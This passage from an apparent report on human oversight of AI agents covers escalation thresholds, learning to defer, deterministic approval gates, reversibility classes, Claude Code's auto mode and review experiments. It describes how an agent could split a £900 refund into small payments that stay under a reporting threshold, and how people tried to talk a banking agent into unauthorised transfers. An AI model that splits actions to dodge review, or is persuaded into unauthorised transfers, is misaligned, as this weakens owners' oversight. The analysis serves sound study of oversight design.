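| £600 | £2.70 | £0.54 | £22.14 | Reviews every refund |
| £300 | £1.35 | £0.27 | £11.07 | Reviews none |

At £600, most reviews cost more than they save. Reviewing only refunds that follow an exchange would leave the shop about £2.01 better off per refund after review costs, compared with 70p for reviewing them all. At £300, the rule skips reviews that would save more than five times their cost.

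The owner could put exchanges in a class of their own. The rule would still be outcome-blind, because anyone can see that a refund follows an exchange without judging whether the shop owes it. But the more finely she divides the classes, the closer each average comes to an estimate for the individual refund. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a practical limit for approval rules based on reversibility and impact, since classes that are too coarse block safe actions and classes that are too fine are hard to maintain.

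The formula's terms also partly show what people can infer from a level or an approval. If errors are equally common at all amounts, a refund above £1,000 is as likely to be wrong as one below it, so the level gives no information about whether the refund is right. An approval gives some information, depending on how many errors the manager catches. If she catches 90 per cent of errors and refuses no correct refunds, the chance that a refund is wrong falls from one in 200 before her review to about one in 2,000 after she approves it. If she catches 20 per cent, it falls only to about one in 250.

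### The splitting problem

Suppose the agent splits a £900 refund into ten refunds of £90. Under the shop's rule, a single £900 payment would trigger a report to staff, but each £90 payment is below £100, so staff aren't told about any of them. The shop pays out the same amount either way. Lowering the first threshold to £50 doesn't help, because the agent could split the £900 into nineteen refunds of less than £50.

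A better-calculated threshold doesn't solve the problem either. With the 90 per cent manager, reviewing the whole £900 saves £4.05 and costs £2, so it is worthwhile. Reviewing one £90 refund saves only about 40p, so a rule that applied the formula correctly to each payment would send none of the ten for review. But if the agent had confused two orders, that one mistake would have caused all ten payments, and a single review could have stopped them all. The rule fails here because it counts one mistake as ten small, separate risks.

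An agent can split a payment without bad intent, for example by refunding a large order item by item. The usual remedy is to apply the threshold to a total, such as everything paid on one order or to one customer in a month. That rule is still outcome-blind, but the owner has to decide what counts as one action. A limit per customer misses a person with two accounts, and a monthly limit misses payments spread over two months. Totals also catch harmless cases, such as a loyal customer who buys and returns a lot.

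### Rules that estimate the chance of error

Another family of rules is meant to supply the p that outcome-blind rules lack. In early work on character recognition, Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, so that a machine could decline to read an unclear character. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rejection rule and related the number of errors to the number of rejections.

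Under Chow's rule, the machine gives each possible answer a probability and rejects the case if the most likely answer's probability is below a threshold. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) gives this threshold as 1 − λ, where the penalty is 1 for an error and λ for a rejection. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), with two possible answers and a rejection penalty of 0.2, the machine answers only when it is more than 80 per cent sure of one of them.

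In the shop, a rejection would send the refund to the manager. If she caught every error, the cost of a rejection relative to that of an error would be the £2 review divided by the amount at stake. The agent should then escalate an £80 refund when it is less than 97.5 per cent sure, and a £5,000 refund when it is less than 99.96 per cent sure. This is the earlier formula with a separate estimate of p for each refund and a catch rate of 100 per cent. A single confidence threshold for all refunds, such as the 90 per cent used as an example earlier, will therefore usually be wrong.

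In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons for rejecting a case. A case can be ambiguous, as when an order record doesn't show whether a kettle broke before or after delivery. It can also be novel, or very different from the cases the model learned from, such as the shop's first refund in a foreign currency. A program that checks only for novelty can be a separate filter that doesn't use the model's answer. Such a filter comes close to an outcome-blind rule, like the trigger for outlier behaviour described earlier. Hendrickx and colleagues note that separate filters often perform worse because they can't learn from the model's mistakes.

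Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty for rejecting a case, regardless of how good the person is at that case. Learning to defer takes the person's ability into account. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier together with a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or a human expert should answer. If all errors are penalized equally and using the expert's time carries no penalty, the best rejector hands a case to the expert when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier.

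Comparing the agent's confidence with the manager's accuracy can reverse the result of a simple confidence rule. If the agent is 85 per cent sure about a refund and the manager gets such cases right 80 per cent of the time, the agent should decide the case itself. If the agent is 95 per cent sure but the manager can phone the supplier and would be right 99 per cent of the time, the agent should pass the case on. A 90 per cent confidence threshold gives the wrong result in both cases.

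Training the two parts together also lets the classifier focus on the cases it keeps. Mozannar and Sontag describe a data set with two groups of cases, one of which the expert classifies perfectly. A simple classifier trained to fit both groups does badly on both, but one that ignores the expert's group can do well on the other. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) reports experiments in which models that learned to defer were more accurate than models that learned only to reject, whatever share of cases they handed over.

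### When the system is confidently wrong

These methods work only if the estimates are accurate. A system's confidence is calibrated if the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time, and likewise at every other level. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance of errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate.

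Suppose the agent confuses two orders and wrongly becomes 99.8 per cent sure that the shop owes a customer £600. On that estimate, a review by the manager who catches 90 per cent of wrong refunds would save £1.08 on average and cost £2, so the agent pays without asking. The same confusion caused the wrong refund and made the agent too confident to ask for a review. A fixed threshold of £444 would have sent the refund to the manager however sure the agent was.

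Rules for setting cases aside can fail when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that interpret satellite images, setting aside the 10 per cent of cases in which each model was least confident. On clean images, confidence was a useful guide to which answers were right. As the researchers degraded the images, the gain in accuracy from setting cases aside fell to zero, and the most overconfident models' remaining answers were less accurate than the full set. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) added noise and blur to medical images and found that learned deferral could consistently hand over images the model had classified correctly instead of those it had got wrong.

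More data may not correct the problem. To train their system, Mozannar and Sontag need examples that include both the expert's decision and the right answer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers systems that learn during use, where human feedback arrives late and covers only some cases. If the shop's agent learned only from refunds that the manager reviewed, it would never learn from the £600 mistake, because it was confident about that refund and didn't send it to her. Sending her a random sample of all refunds would provide some of the missing data, though this rule also selects cases without judging outcomes.

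Designers can also combine the two approaches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. Any one condition is enough, so the agent escalates an irreversible action however confident it is. But a small, reversible mistake made with high confidence meets none of the conditions. Neither do the ten £90 refunds, if the spending limit applies to each payment and the shop classes refunds as reversible.

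### The case for outcome-blind rules

When an agent escalates according to its own confidence, its owner has delegated the choice of when to supervise it. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit prefer rules to delegation when no trustworthy delegate is available or when people need to plan. Under the shop's rule, staff can tell customers at the till whether a refund will need approval, and the manager can estimate her workload from last month's sales. They also recommend rules for organisations with high staff turnover, because new employees can apply a threshold on their first day.

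Outcome-blind rules are also easy to audit. An auditor with a list of payments and approvals can find every unapproved refund above £1,000 without deciding whether the shop owed it. To check a rule based on confidence, she would need the version of the model that was running and the information it had at the time. Even then, she would learn only that the agent's reported confidence was 99.8 per cent, not whether it was justified.

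The third advantage is that the rule can be applied without knowing which past refunds were right, because it only compares an amount with £1,000. Choosing a good threshold is harder because it requires at least rough values for p and d, but a modest sample of checked refunds can provide an average. A system that learns to defer needs enough checked cases to distinguish between different kinds of refund.

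Predictability also makes it easier to split payments on purpose. In the earlier example, a rule that treated all £600 refunds alike cost the shop £1.31 more per refund than reviewing only those that followed an exchange. The formula can't show whether predictability and easy audits are worth £1.31, because it includes no value for either.

### How much the person can change

The cost formula assumes that a reviewer who catches an error prevents the loss. But if a manager can only block the £60 kettle refund, not raise it to £80, blocking it leaves the customer with nothing.

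Chiodo and colleagues define such limits precisely. They model a human–machine arrangement as an oracle machine, a program that stops at certain points, puts a question to an outside source and continues with whatever answer it receives. The person is the source, and the model doesn't assume that their answers are correct or consistent. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible results. The power to halt the program doesn't count. This produces three types of arrangement:

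- In trivial monitoring, such as a button that approves or denies, the program asks no real queries. In computing terms, it defines a total function, because its input alone fixes the result.
- In an endpoint action, the program asks one real query at the end, and the answer is the result. This corresponds to a many-one reduction. The manager would be in this position if she could enter the correct amount for the kettle.
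- In an involved interaction, the program asks more than one real query, possibly with no fixed limit, and works on the answers in between. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

The types can be hard to identify in practice. A program can appear to consult a person while asking pointless questions or ignoring the answers. Counting the questions doesn't show which ones mattered, so an investigator has to analyse the whole computation to rule this out.

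Chiodo and colleagues also claim that designers face an unavoidable trade-off between clear explanations and clear responsibility. Each real query reveals something about what the program is doing, so an interaction with many queries is easier to explain than a single output from a black box. But as the chain of questions and answers grows, it becomes harder to tell which human or machine step caused a bad result.

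The trade-off between explainability and responsibility rests on an informal argument, because the formal model defines queries and reductions but neither of those two terms. A case in the paper's appendix counts against the trade-off. A fixed series of yes-or-no questions is computationally equivalent to one large question at the end, so twenty such questions are equivalent to a single choice from about a million options. The result depends on the person's choices in the same way in both versions, and the effect of those choices is equally traceable, so responsibility is no harder to assign with twenty questions. But the twenty questions give a better explanation, because they are far easier to follow and a reader could use a log of the answers to find which one was wrong.

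An arrangement with only one query can also make the result easy to explain and show clearly who chose it. For example, the shop's software could show its arithmetic, including the price paid, the fee deducted and the policy clause it applied, and then prompt the manager to enter the amount.

The claim is more convincing for open-ended exchanges in which each answer changes the next question. Suppose the manager says that a kettle isn't faulty, so the agent asks about the return date and never asks about the damage. To find out whether her first answer caused the wrong refund, an investigator would have to know how she would have answered questions the agent never asked. Chiodo and colleagues point out that the investigator may be unable to determine this even with a complete log. The trade-off is therefore a risk in long exchanges of this kind, but some arrangements that involve a person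 more closely can avoid it. The clear attribution at the other end of the scale also has limits, because it identifies who gave the final answer but not whether that person had the information or the time to give a better one.

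## How software gates decide when an AI agent must ask

An AI agent moves money or deletes files through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request, written by the agent's language model, that names a function and supplies the details. Other software then runs the function. To refund £5,000, the shop's agent calls the refund function with an order number, an amount and a currency. A gate is a program that receives the call before the function runs and determines what happens to it, so it is a natural place to put an assignment rule.

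### From tool call to decision

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes the Open Agent Passport, an open specification for such a gate. The gate uses three inputs:

- the tool call and its details
- the agent's passport, a signed credential that lists the kinds of action the agent may take and its limits
- a policy for the kind of action requested

One of the published policies covers refunds. It requires an amount, a currency and a reason code. It denies a refund that exceeds the passport's per-transaction limit, uses an unsupported currency or has a reason code that isn't on the approved list. The gate can allow a call, deny it or escalate it to a person, and it signs a record of each decision.

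Suppose the shop sets a limit of £10,000, and the agent requests the £5,000 piano refund with the reason code "faulty". The gate checks that the passport is active and covers refunds. It then finds the refund policy, checks that the passport meets the policy's minimum standard of identity verification, and applies each rule in turn. The gate denies the refund if any check fails or the policy is missing. Otherwise, it escalates the refund if the passport's approval setting is on and allows it if the setting is off.

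None of these steps determines whether the piano is faulty, because the gate only compares the reason code the agent supplies with a list. Uchibeke acknowledges that the design does not protect against actions that are within an agent's authority but have unintended effects, and the mistaken £80 refund is one of these.

The published algorithm can't reproduce the shop's three bands either. The approval setting belongs to the passport, and the gate checks it only after the refund has passed the other rules. The setting is either on or off, so the manager has to approve every permitted refund, including the £3 ones, or none of them. The shop would need to implement its £1,000 threshold elsewhere. The reference software also doesn't implement escalation yet, so organisations that want human approval have to build it into their own applications. Uchibeke has therefore built and tested mostly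 access control so far.

The specification requires the gate to be deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same decision. Its rules can only compare values and check whether an item is on a list, and the gate doesn't use a language model. An auditor can therefore rerun an old decision and expect the same result. If the result differs, either somebody changed an input or the software has a fault. A deterministic decision can still be wrong, and the gate would allow the mistaken £80 refund every time.

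APort, the company Uchibeke founded, tested the gate in a public contest where people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded. The gate denied only five transfers, and almost all the other failed attempts ended because the model declined to request one. Under the strictest policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded, but Uchibeke describes that policy as giving the agent no capabilities and a limit of $0, so the gate would have denied any transfer, legitimate or not. The contest supports the claim that persuading the model doesn't change the gate's decision, but it can't show how many bad transfers would get through a gate that also had to allow ordinary ones.

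### What happens after the manager says yes

A deterministic gate needs some way to take account of things that change. The shop might limit refunds to £2,000 a day, in which case a £500 refund could be acceptable in the morning and too much by the afternoon. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, handles this by making the system's recorded state one of the inputs. The decision is

B(A, P, S) ∈ {PERMIT, DEFER, DENY}

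where A is the action, P is the policy and S is the state, which includes budgets, counters and approvals. The action runs only if the result is PERMIT. The afternoon refund can get a different answer because the running total in S is different, so the gate is still deterministic.

Approvals work in the same way. When a person approves an action, the approval becomes part of S, and the gate evaluates the action again. For the piano, the sequence would be:

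1. On Tuesday, the agent requests a £5,000 refund. S contains no approval, so the gate returns DEFER.
2. On Thursday, the manager approves the request. The software records her approval in S but doesn't pay the customer yet.
3. The gate evaluates the same request with the new S. If nothing else stands in the way, it returns PERMIT and the shop pays.

If the owner lowered the maximum refund to £4,000 on Wednesday, the third step returns DENY even though the manager approved the payment. Her approval is necessary but not sufficient. In Fatmi's example, the gate defers an email. If the gate re-evaluates the email with the same inputs, it returns DEFER again, but if the policy is stricter or the state has changed, it returns DENY.

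The second evaluation is useful because conditions may have changed since the manager approved the refund. But it only covers conditions that somebody recorded. If a colleague refunded the customer by bank transfer on Wednesday and didn't enter it in the system, the gate would still return PERMIT on Thursday.

Before evaluating an action, Faramesh converts it into a standard record of who is acting, on which system, the requested operation, the object it affects and how far the effects could spread. Requests to "deploy" a service to "prod" and to "release" it to "production" become the same record, so they get the same decision. The record leaves out the agent's explanation for the request because its wording varies between runs. This keeps the gate's decisions consistent, but the manager can't judge the piano refund from an amount and an order number, so the shop would have to show her the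 customer's complaint separately.

Fatmi deliberately excludes whether the agent's intent is correct, arguing that a gate that tried to enforce this would no longer be deterministic. The gate therefore does not judge outcomes, and S records only that the manager approved.

The published tests measure consistency. On a single computer, Fatmi's prototype received a million duplicate requests for one action from 64 parallel processes and never carried it out twice. In another test, 500 processes waited for one approval, and all of them received the same decision. A shop would want both properties, since a network fault could otherwise make it pay £5,000 twice. It would also have to include the order number in the record, or the gate might treat the second of two identical refunds as a duplicate. The tests involved no real approvers and didn't measure how many wrong actions the gate let through.

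### Autonomy apart from permission

An agent can have permission to do something without having permission to do it alone. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, makes these two separate settings. In the paper's example of a trading agent, the owner marks each action as permitted or prohibited, and the software denies any consequential action that she hasn't marked. A separate scale determines how independently the agent can act:

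- A0: it can only observe.
- A1: it can analyse, recommend and propose actions, but can't carry them out.
- A2: it can act after a person approves.
- A3: it can act alone within set limits.
- A4: it can also delegate limited authority to other agents.

The trading agent has permission to buy and sell three companies' shares in orders of up to $30,000. Moving it from A3 to A2 doesn't change that permission, but a person must then approve each order. Moving it up to A4 wouldn't let it withdraw cash, because the owner has prohibited withdrawals at every level.

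The owner sets the agent's maximum authority, and the software determines how much of it the current evidence justifies. Shajari distinguishes between whether evidence is valid and whether it still applies. A test of the agent in a calm market remains valid after prices start to swing wildly, but it no longer shows much about how the agent will perform.

Shajari tested this with scripted scenarios and a simulated broker. In one scenario, the market moved into conditions that the agent's evaluation hadn't covered. Although the agent hadn't changed, its level fell from A3 to A1, its largest permitted order fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and it lost access to live trading. It regained its authority when the market returned to normal. In another scenario, which resembles the piano sequence, the software authorised an order, the agent's authority then shrank, and the gate rejected the order because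 the authorisation was out of date.

Another scenario applied two policies to identical evidence. The cautious policy put the agent at A1 with a $1,000 limit and no live trading. The more tolerant policy kept it at A3 with a $5,000 limit and live trading. Someone who knows only that an agent is at A3 therefore can't tell whether the evidence is strong or the owner accepts more risk.

Evaluation results describe the agent in general, as average reliability does in Parasuraman and colleagues' model, so an agent at A3 can still place a foolish $900 order without asking anyone. Shajari, who has applied for patents in this area, claims only that the mechanisms work in this one implementation, not that they prevent harm in other fields.

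The labels can also mislead, because the same label can mean different things on different scales. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses a scale from A1 to A5 to rate how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume for an agent. Its A3, nicknamed "eyes on", is an agent that people supervise and can interrupt, whereas an A3 agent on Shajari's scale acts without approval inside its limits. If a supplier promises an "A3 agent" without naming the scale, the customer doesn't know whether anyone has to watch it.

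### Asking when nobody can easily undo it

Gates can also use reversibility to decide when an agent must ask. Safin and Balta determine reversibility from what a tool does and what a rollback would require in practice. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) also consider who would perform the rollback. If an agent lacks the authority to restore a file, its change to that file doesn't count as fully restorable, even if an administrator could restore it in a minute. Waghmare and Sufi sort tools into five classes, which the table illustrates with examples from the shop.

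| Class | What recovery involves | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action has no outside effect | Looking up an order | Act alone |
| R1 | The agent can restore a saved earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Editing a private stock note after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Placing a supplier order that the shop can cancel for a fixed fee | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
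| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Paying a refund that only the customer can return | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can undo it or make up for it | Emailing a customer's address to a stranger | Never act alone |

The software that applies these classes asks a person for approval at R2 and above. For R0 and R1 it makes no decision, so the agent's existing permission settings apply and may still require approval. An unclassified tool normally counts as R4.

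Under this scheme, the £80 refund would wait for the manager, and so would a £3 refund, because the class depends on how the shop could get the money back, not on the amount. Waghmare and Sufi don't intend reversibility to replace limits based on severity. A shop could combine the two by giving the agent a small budget for refunds.

Rating how reversible an action is takes a good deal of judgement. The researchers first classified 536 tools with the help of AI. Sufi, a co-author, then reviewed a sample of 150, mostly by approving ratings an AI system had proposed, and settled on a rating for 148. Only 75 of these matched the original class, while 67 were higher and six were lower. Many ratings differed because of assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change or who could reverse it. Sufi's AI-assisted review can't establish which ratings were right, but a tool on the border between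 R1 and R2 might need approval under one rating and not under the other.

The software followed its rules in all 738 checks. Waghmare and Sufi point out that they derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks couldn't reveal a bad rule.

The researchers also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of AI agents to find where the gate would have required approval. In 29 of these runs, they could trace a successful attack to a particular action. A version of the gate that also tracks what the agent has read would have required approval before all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data. The whole difference came from treating web page visits as a possible way for information to leak. When the researchers treated those visits as ordinary reading, the gate would also have required approval before only 18 of the actions.

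The finer classes didn't reduce the number of approval requests. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have triggered 1,904 requests and the simpler rule 1,895. The agent completed its task in 770 of these runs, but only 119 of those 770 would have had no requests. If most requests concern harmless actions, reviewers may stop reading them closely.

The replay used runs that had already happened, so nobody answered the requests. Asking before 29 harmful actions prevents 29 attacks only if the reviewer refuses every time. The manager who catches 20 per cent of errors would prevent about six.

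Separate experiments tested whether people could undo actions in practice. In one, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's work in all four trials. A method that merged the changes kept the colleague's work, and when both edits affected the same line, it stopped and left the file unchanged. Another experiment used Git, a program that tracks versions of code. The documented way to undo a step lost information about an unfinished merge, although the tool had an R1 rating.

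Closing a browser tab is hard to classify because whether unsaved text can be recovered depends on the browser and the web page. Reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three restored unsaved text from a rich-text editor. A gate that uses only the tool's name can therefore misclassify the action. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that people can state and test assumptions about recovery, but that their evidence doesn't show that the system reduces harm in real use.

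### Levels earned by past work

Some schemes adjust the level of control over time based on the agent's past results. The shop's owner might require approval for every refund in the first month, then require it only for larger refunds if the manager finds few mistakes.

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose detailed rules of this kind for robots in places such as hospitals and care homes. Each authorisation covers one robot, one type of task and one site, and it starts as provisional. To qualify for conditional autonomy around people in an institution, a robot needs at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. It must also score at least 98 per cent for following its fallback procedure, which includes moving to a safe position and calling a named person. It can't have an unresolved incident as serious as a minor injury or a near miss. If the robot later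 falls below the required standard, it automatically loses one level of autonomy.

The limit allows one intervention in exactly 400 hours, so a trial of that length provides little evidence for telling a good robot from a mediocre one. If problems occur independently at a steady rate, a robot that needs intervention twice as often as the limit allows would average two interventions in 400 hours, but would still have at most one, and so pass this condition, about 41 per cent of the time. A robot whose true rate is exactly at the limit would fail about 26 per cent of the time. A longer trial would reduce both errors but require more supervision.

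The record also depends on how many problems the supervisor notices. If the supervisor notices only half of them, a robot with twice the permitted rate of problems looks acceptable, so careless checking can lead to less supervision. Planting errors, as Hsu and colleagues suggest for approvals, would help show whether a clean record came from good work or poor checking.

Eide and Holt limit how much autonomy a robot can gain from a good record. A robot that physically assists people can't move beyond supervised work, however many hours it has completed, and experience in a care home doesn't count towards permission to work in a private house. Robots that learn on site also have a lower maximum level, because they may behave differently a month after building up their record. Nobody has validated the proposed hours and rates, and Eide and Holt both work on the scheme at the company that developed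 it.

People's judgments of the robot's past work affect the level here, since someone who intervenes usually thinks the robot is doing something wrong. But the level for the robot's next action doesn't depend on whether that action is right. A refund agent with a perfect record on kettle refunds would handle its first piano refund at the level it earned from kettles, unless the owner treated pianos as a separate task.

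### A gate that inspects the action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026 and made a default in August. The mode applies fixed rules first. If they don't determine whether an action can proceed, a language model assesses whether the user asked for it. The model can block the action, and after repeated blocks Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

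Suppose a developer asks the agent to correct a spelling mistake on a web page, and the agent also tries to delete an old folder. A fixed rule about deletions might stop it, but would also stop a deletion the developer had requested. The model can distinguish the two because it compares the action with the request.

This comparison is partly a merits check, because auto mode estimates whether the action follows the user's instructions, which is one standard for a correct action. By the strict definition, the gate is therefore not outcome-blind. But the check is narrower than judging whether the action is a good idea. If the developer names the wrong folder by mistake, deleting it matches the request exactly, so the comparison gives no grounds to block the deletion.

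The gate's main advantage is that it can stop a small, unrequested action without asking a person about every small action. When an action goes ahead without human approval, that is also weak evidence that someone requested it, which isn't true under the shop's rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of 1,000 actions are unrequested, and the model blocks eight of those along with five legitimate ones. Two of the 987 actions that go ahead are unrequested, so the unrequested share falls from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

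The drawback is that the model's mistakes now affect when a person takes part. If the model wrongly classifies an action as one the user asked for, the action goes ahead and the user may never learn of it. The return to manual approval doesn't help in that case, because it depends on how often the model blocks actions. A model that misses problems blocks fewer actions, so the user is less likely to be asked when the model is doing badly.

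Auditing is also harder, as it is with confidence-based rules, and an auditor with the same information as the model may still disagree with its answer. Uchibeke argues that even a screening model that gives repeatable answers differs from a written rule, because its decision boundary comes from training and a hostile input can change its output.

Amazon's AgentCore Policy uses written rules to control agents on the Bedrock cloud service. According to Shajari, it checks each request at a gateway and makes deterministic decisions based on rules in a policy language such as Cedar. Fatmi says Cedar policies are fast to apply and can be analysed formally. A company can therefore check in advance which requests a policy will allow, whereas with auto mode it would have to estimate this by testing the model on examples.

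Written rules and models that look for suspicious behaviour catch different mistakes. Uchibeke gives the example of an agent that tries to charge $500 when its limit is $100. A written rule denies the charge, but a model may classify it as an ordinary payment. A $50 charge that the user didn't request is within the limit, so only a comparison with the user's request would reveal the problem. Auto mode applies fixed rules before the model, so it has a chance of catching both mistakes. Neither step would reliably catch a $50 charge if the user named the wrong customer in the request.

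## What controlled experiments show about assigned review

The cost formula depends heavily on the catch rate, which experimenters can measure by planting errors or by following cases until the correct answer is known. In the experiments below, some reviewers stopped about one in seven errors, and others found about three-quarters of the cancers.

### A planted command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared auto mode with people approving each command themselves. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a custom test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because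 only the displayed text had changed.

The testers stopped the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed flat.

Habit or fatigue probably explains much of the fall, but testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, so those who reached their fiftieth may have been less careful from the start. Randomizing when the dangerous prompt appears wouldn't fully solve this, because only testers who get through many prompts would see a late one.

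Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The remaining figures follow from these. Both checks blocked 137 commands, and both allowed 110. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6 per cent of the commands, compared with 89 per cent for auto mode alone. If the two checks had failed independently, testers should have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, not six. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so Ghanem's warning about two models with shared blind spots can also apply to a model and a person.

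These catch rates would considerably change which refunds the shop should review. With a £2 review and one wrong refund in 200, a manager who caught 13.6 per cent of errors should review only refunds above about £2,900, and one who caught 5 per cent should review only those above £8,000. Her approval would also be very weak evidence that a refund was right. It would lower the chance of error from one in 200 to about one in 230 at the higher catch rate, and to one in 210 at the lower.

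The study's results call for caution because Anthropic sells Claude Code and published them to explain why it was changing the default. It also doesn't report what share of harmless commands each check would have stopped in the experiment. Without that false-alarm rate, the 89 per cent is hard to judge, since a check that blocked everything would score 100 per cent. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block, but that figure doesn't separate justified blocks from mistaken ones.

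The testers also had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them careless, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The planted command was unrelated to the task, whereas an agent's real mistakes often arise from the task and may look more plausible.

With 1,053 testers, the average is fairly precise, at roughly 12 to 16 per cent allowing for chance. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the result would be the same if one person in seven read every prompt or if everybody read about one prompt in seven. An employer would choose reviewers better in the first case and send them fewer prompts in the second.

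Anthropic's records from ordinary use give some support to the second explanation. Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code shows them before starting work. So people who approve nearly every command do reject other requests. But plans are also easier to disagree with, and a user may reject one as a matter of taste.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

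### One radiologist or two

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial, reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), tested a rule that assigned one reader or two according to a risk score. Software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2 per cent of the total. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without the software.

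The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups between April 2021 and December 2022, then followed them for two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. The table also includes the number of these cancers, taken from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

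| Result | Software assigned one or two readers | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost no change in needless recalls. The rate of interval cancers, which are found between screenings, was 12 per cent lower with the software, but the margin of error runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers had set out to show that the new procedure was no more than 20 per cent worse, and they did, but they did not show that it was better. Lund University's announcement leads with the reduction in interval cancers, while *European Cancer Prevention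 Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that it was not statistically significant.

Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening found, such as 338 out of 420 (338 plus 82). It rose mainly because screening found more cancers. Because the groups were assigned at random, they should have had about the same number of cancers, but the software group had 65 more on record after two years. Chance may explain some of these. Others would probably have been found later, for instance at the next screening, and a few might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the kind most associated with unnecessary treatment, but found nine more of intermediate grade.

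MASAI is a partial example of setting control without judging the outcome. The action is the radiologist's decision to recall a woman or clear her. The score estimates whether the woman has cancer and is produced before anyone reads the images, so it can't estimate whether that decision is right. A radiologist can correctly clear a woman with a score of 10 or needlessly recall one with a score of 2.

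But the score is still related to the merits, because clearing a woman is a mistake only if she has cancer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single reader misses a quarter of cancers. In a group where one woman in 1,000 has cancer, the reader wrongly clears one woman in 4,000. In a group where 40 in 1,000 have it, the reader wrongly clears one in 100. The rule assigns a second reader to the group where missed cancers are more common. It does less to prevent needless recalls, since most women without cancer have low scores and get one reader.

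The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from this rule. Radiologists in the software group also saw the scores, and for scores of 8 and above the software marked suspicious areas. They turned the marks on only after reading the images. The drop in readings clearly came from assigning one reader to most women, but the extra cancers detected may have come largely from the marks. The researchers also wanted the scores to make readers more alert with high-risk women and slower to recall low-risk ones.

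The radiologists often departed from the software's suggestions. They were told to recall women in roughly the top 1 per cent of risk unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9 per cent of these women. Most of the radiologists were very experienced, with eleven of the sixteen reading more than 5,000 examinations a year.

Other screening trials have found smaller gains. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, one radiologist with software found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study in a programme with one reader per woman, adding software raised cancer detection by 13.8 per cent. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a combined increase of 13 per cent across three studies, but warns against using that figure because the studies addressed different questions.

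Radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD, unlike those in MASAI, read the images without seeing the software's result, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Their independent reading can expose a mistake by the software, but they get no help with an area they overlooked. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the way MASAI combined the radiologists' reading with the software's, along with the different software, might explain its larger gain. Nobody has tested the two arrangements against each other with the same software, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

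### Correcting wrong or unfair advice

Unlike a radiologist, who can check the software against the image, a person who reviews a risk score may have little to check it against. Green and Chen (2019) studied this in *Disparate Interactions* with predictions about criminal defendants in the United States, where judges use such scores when deciding whom to release before trial.

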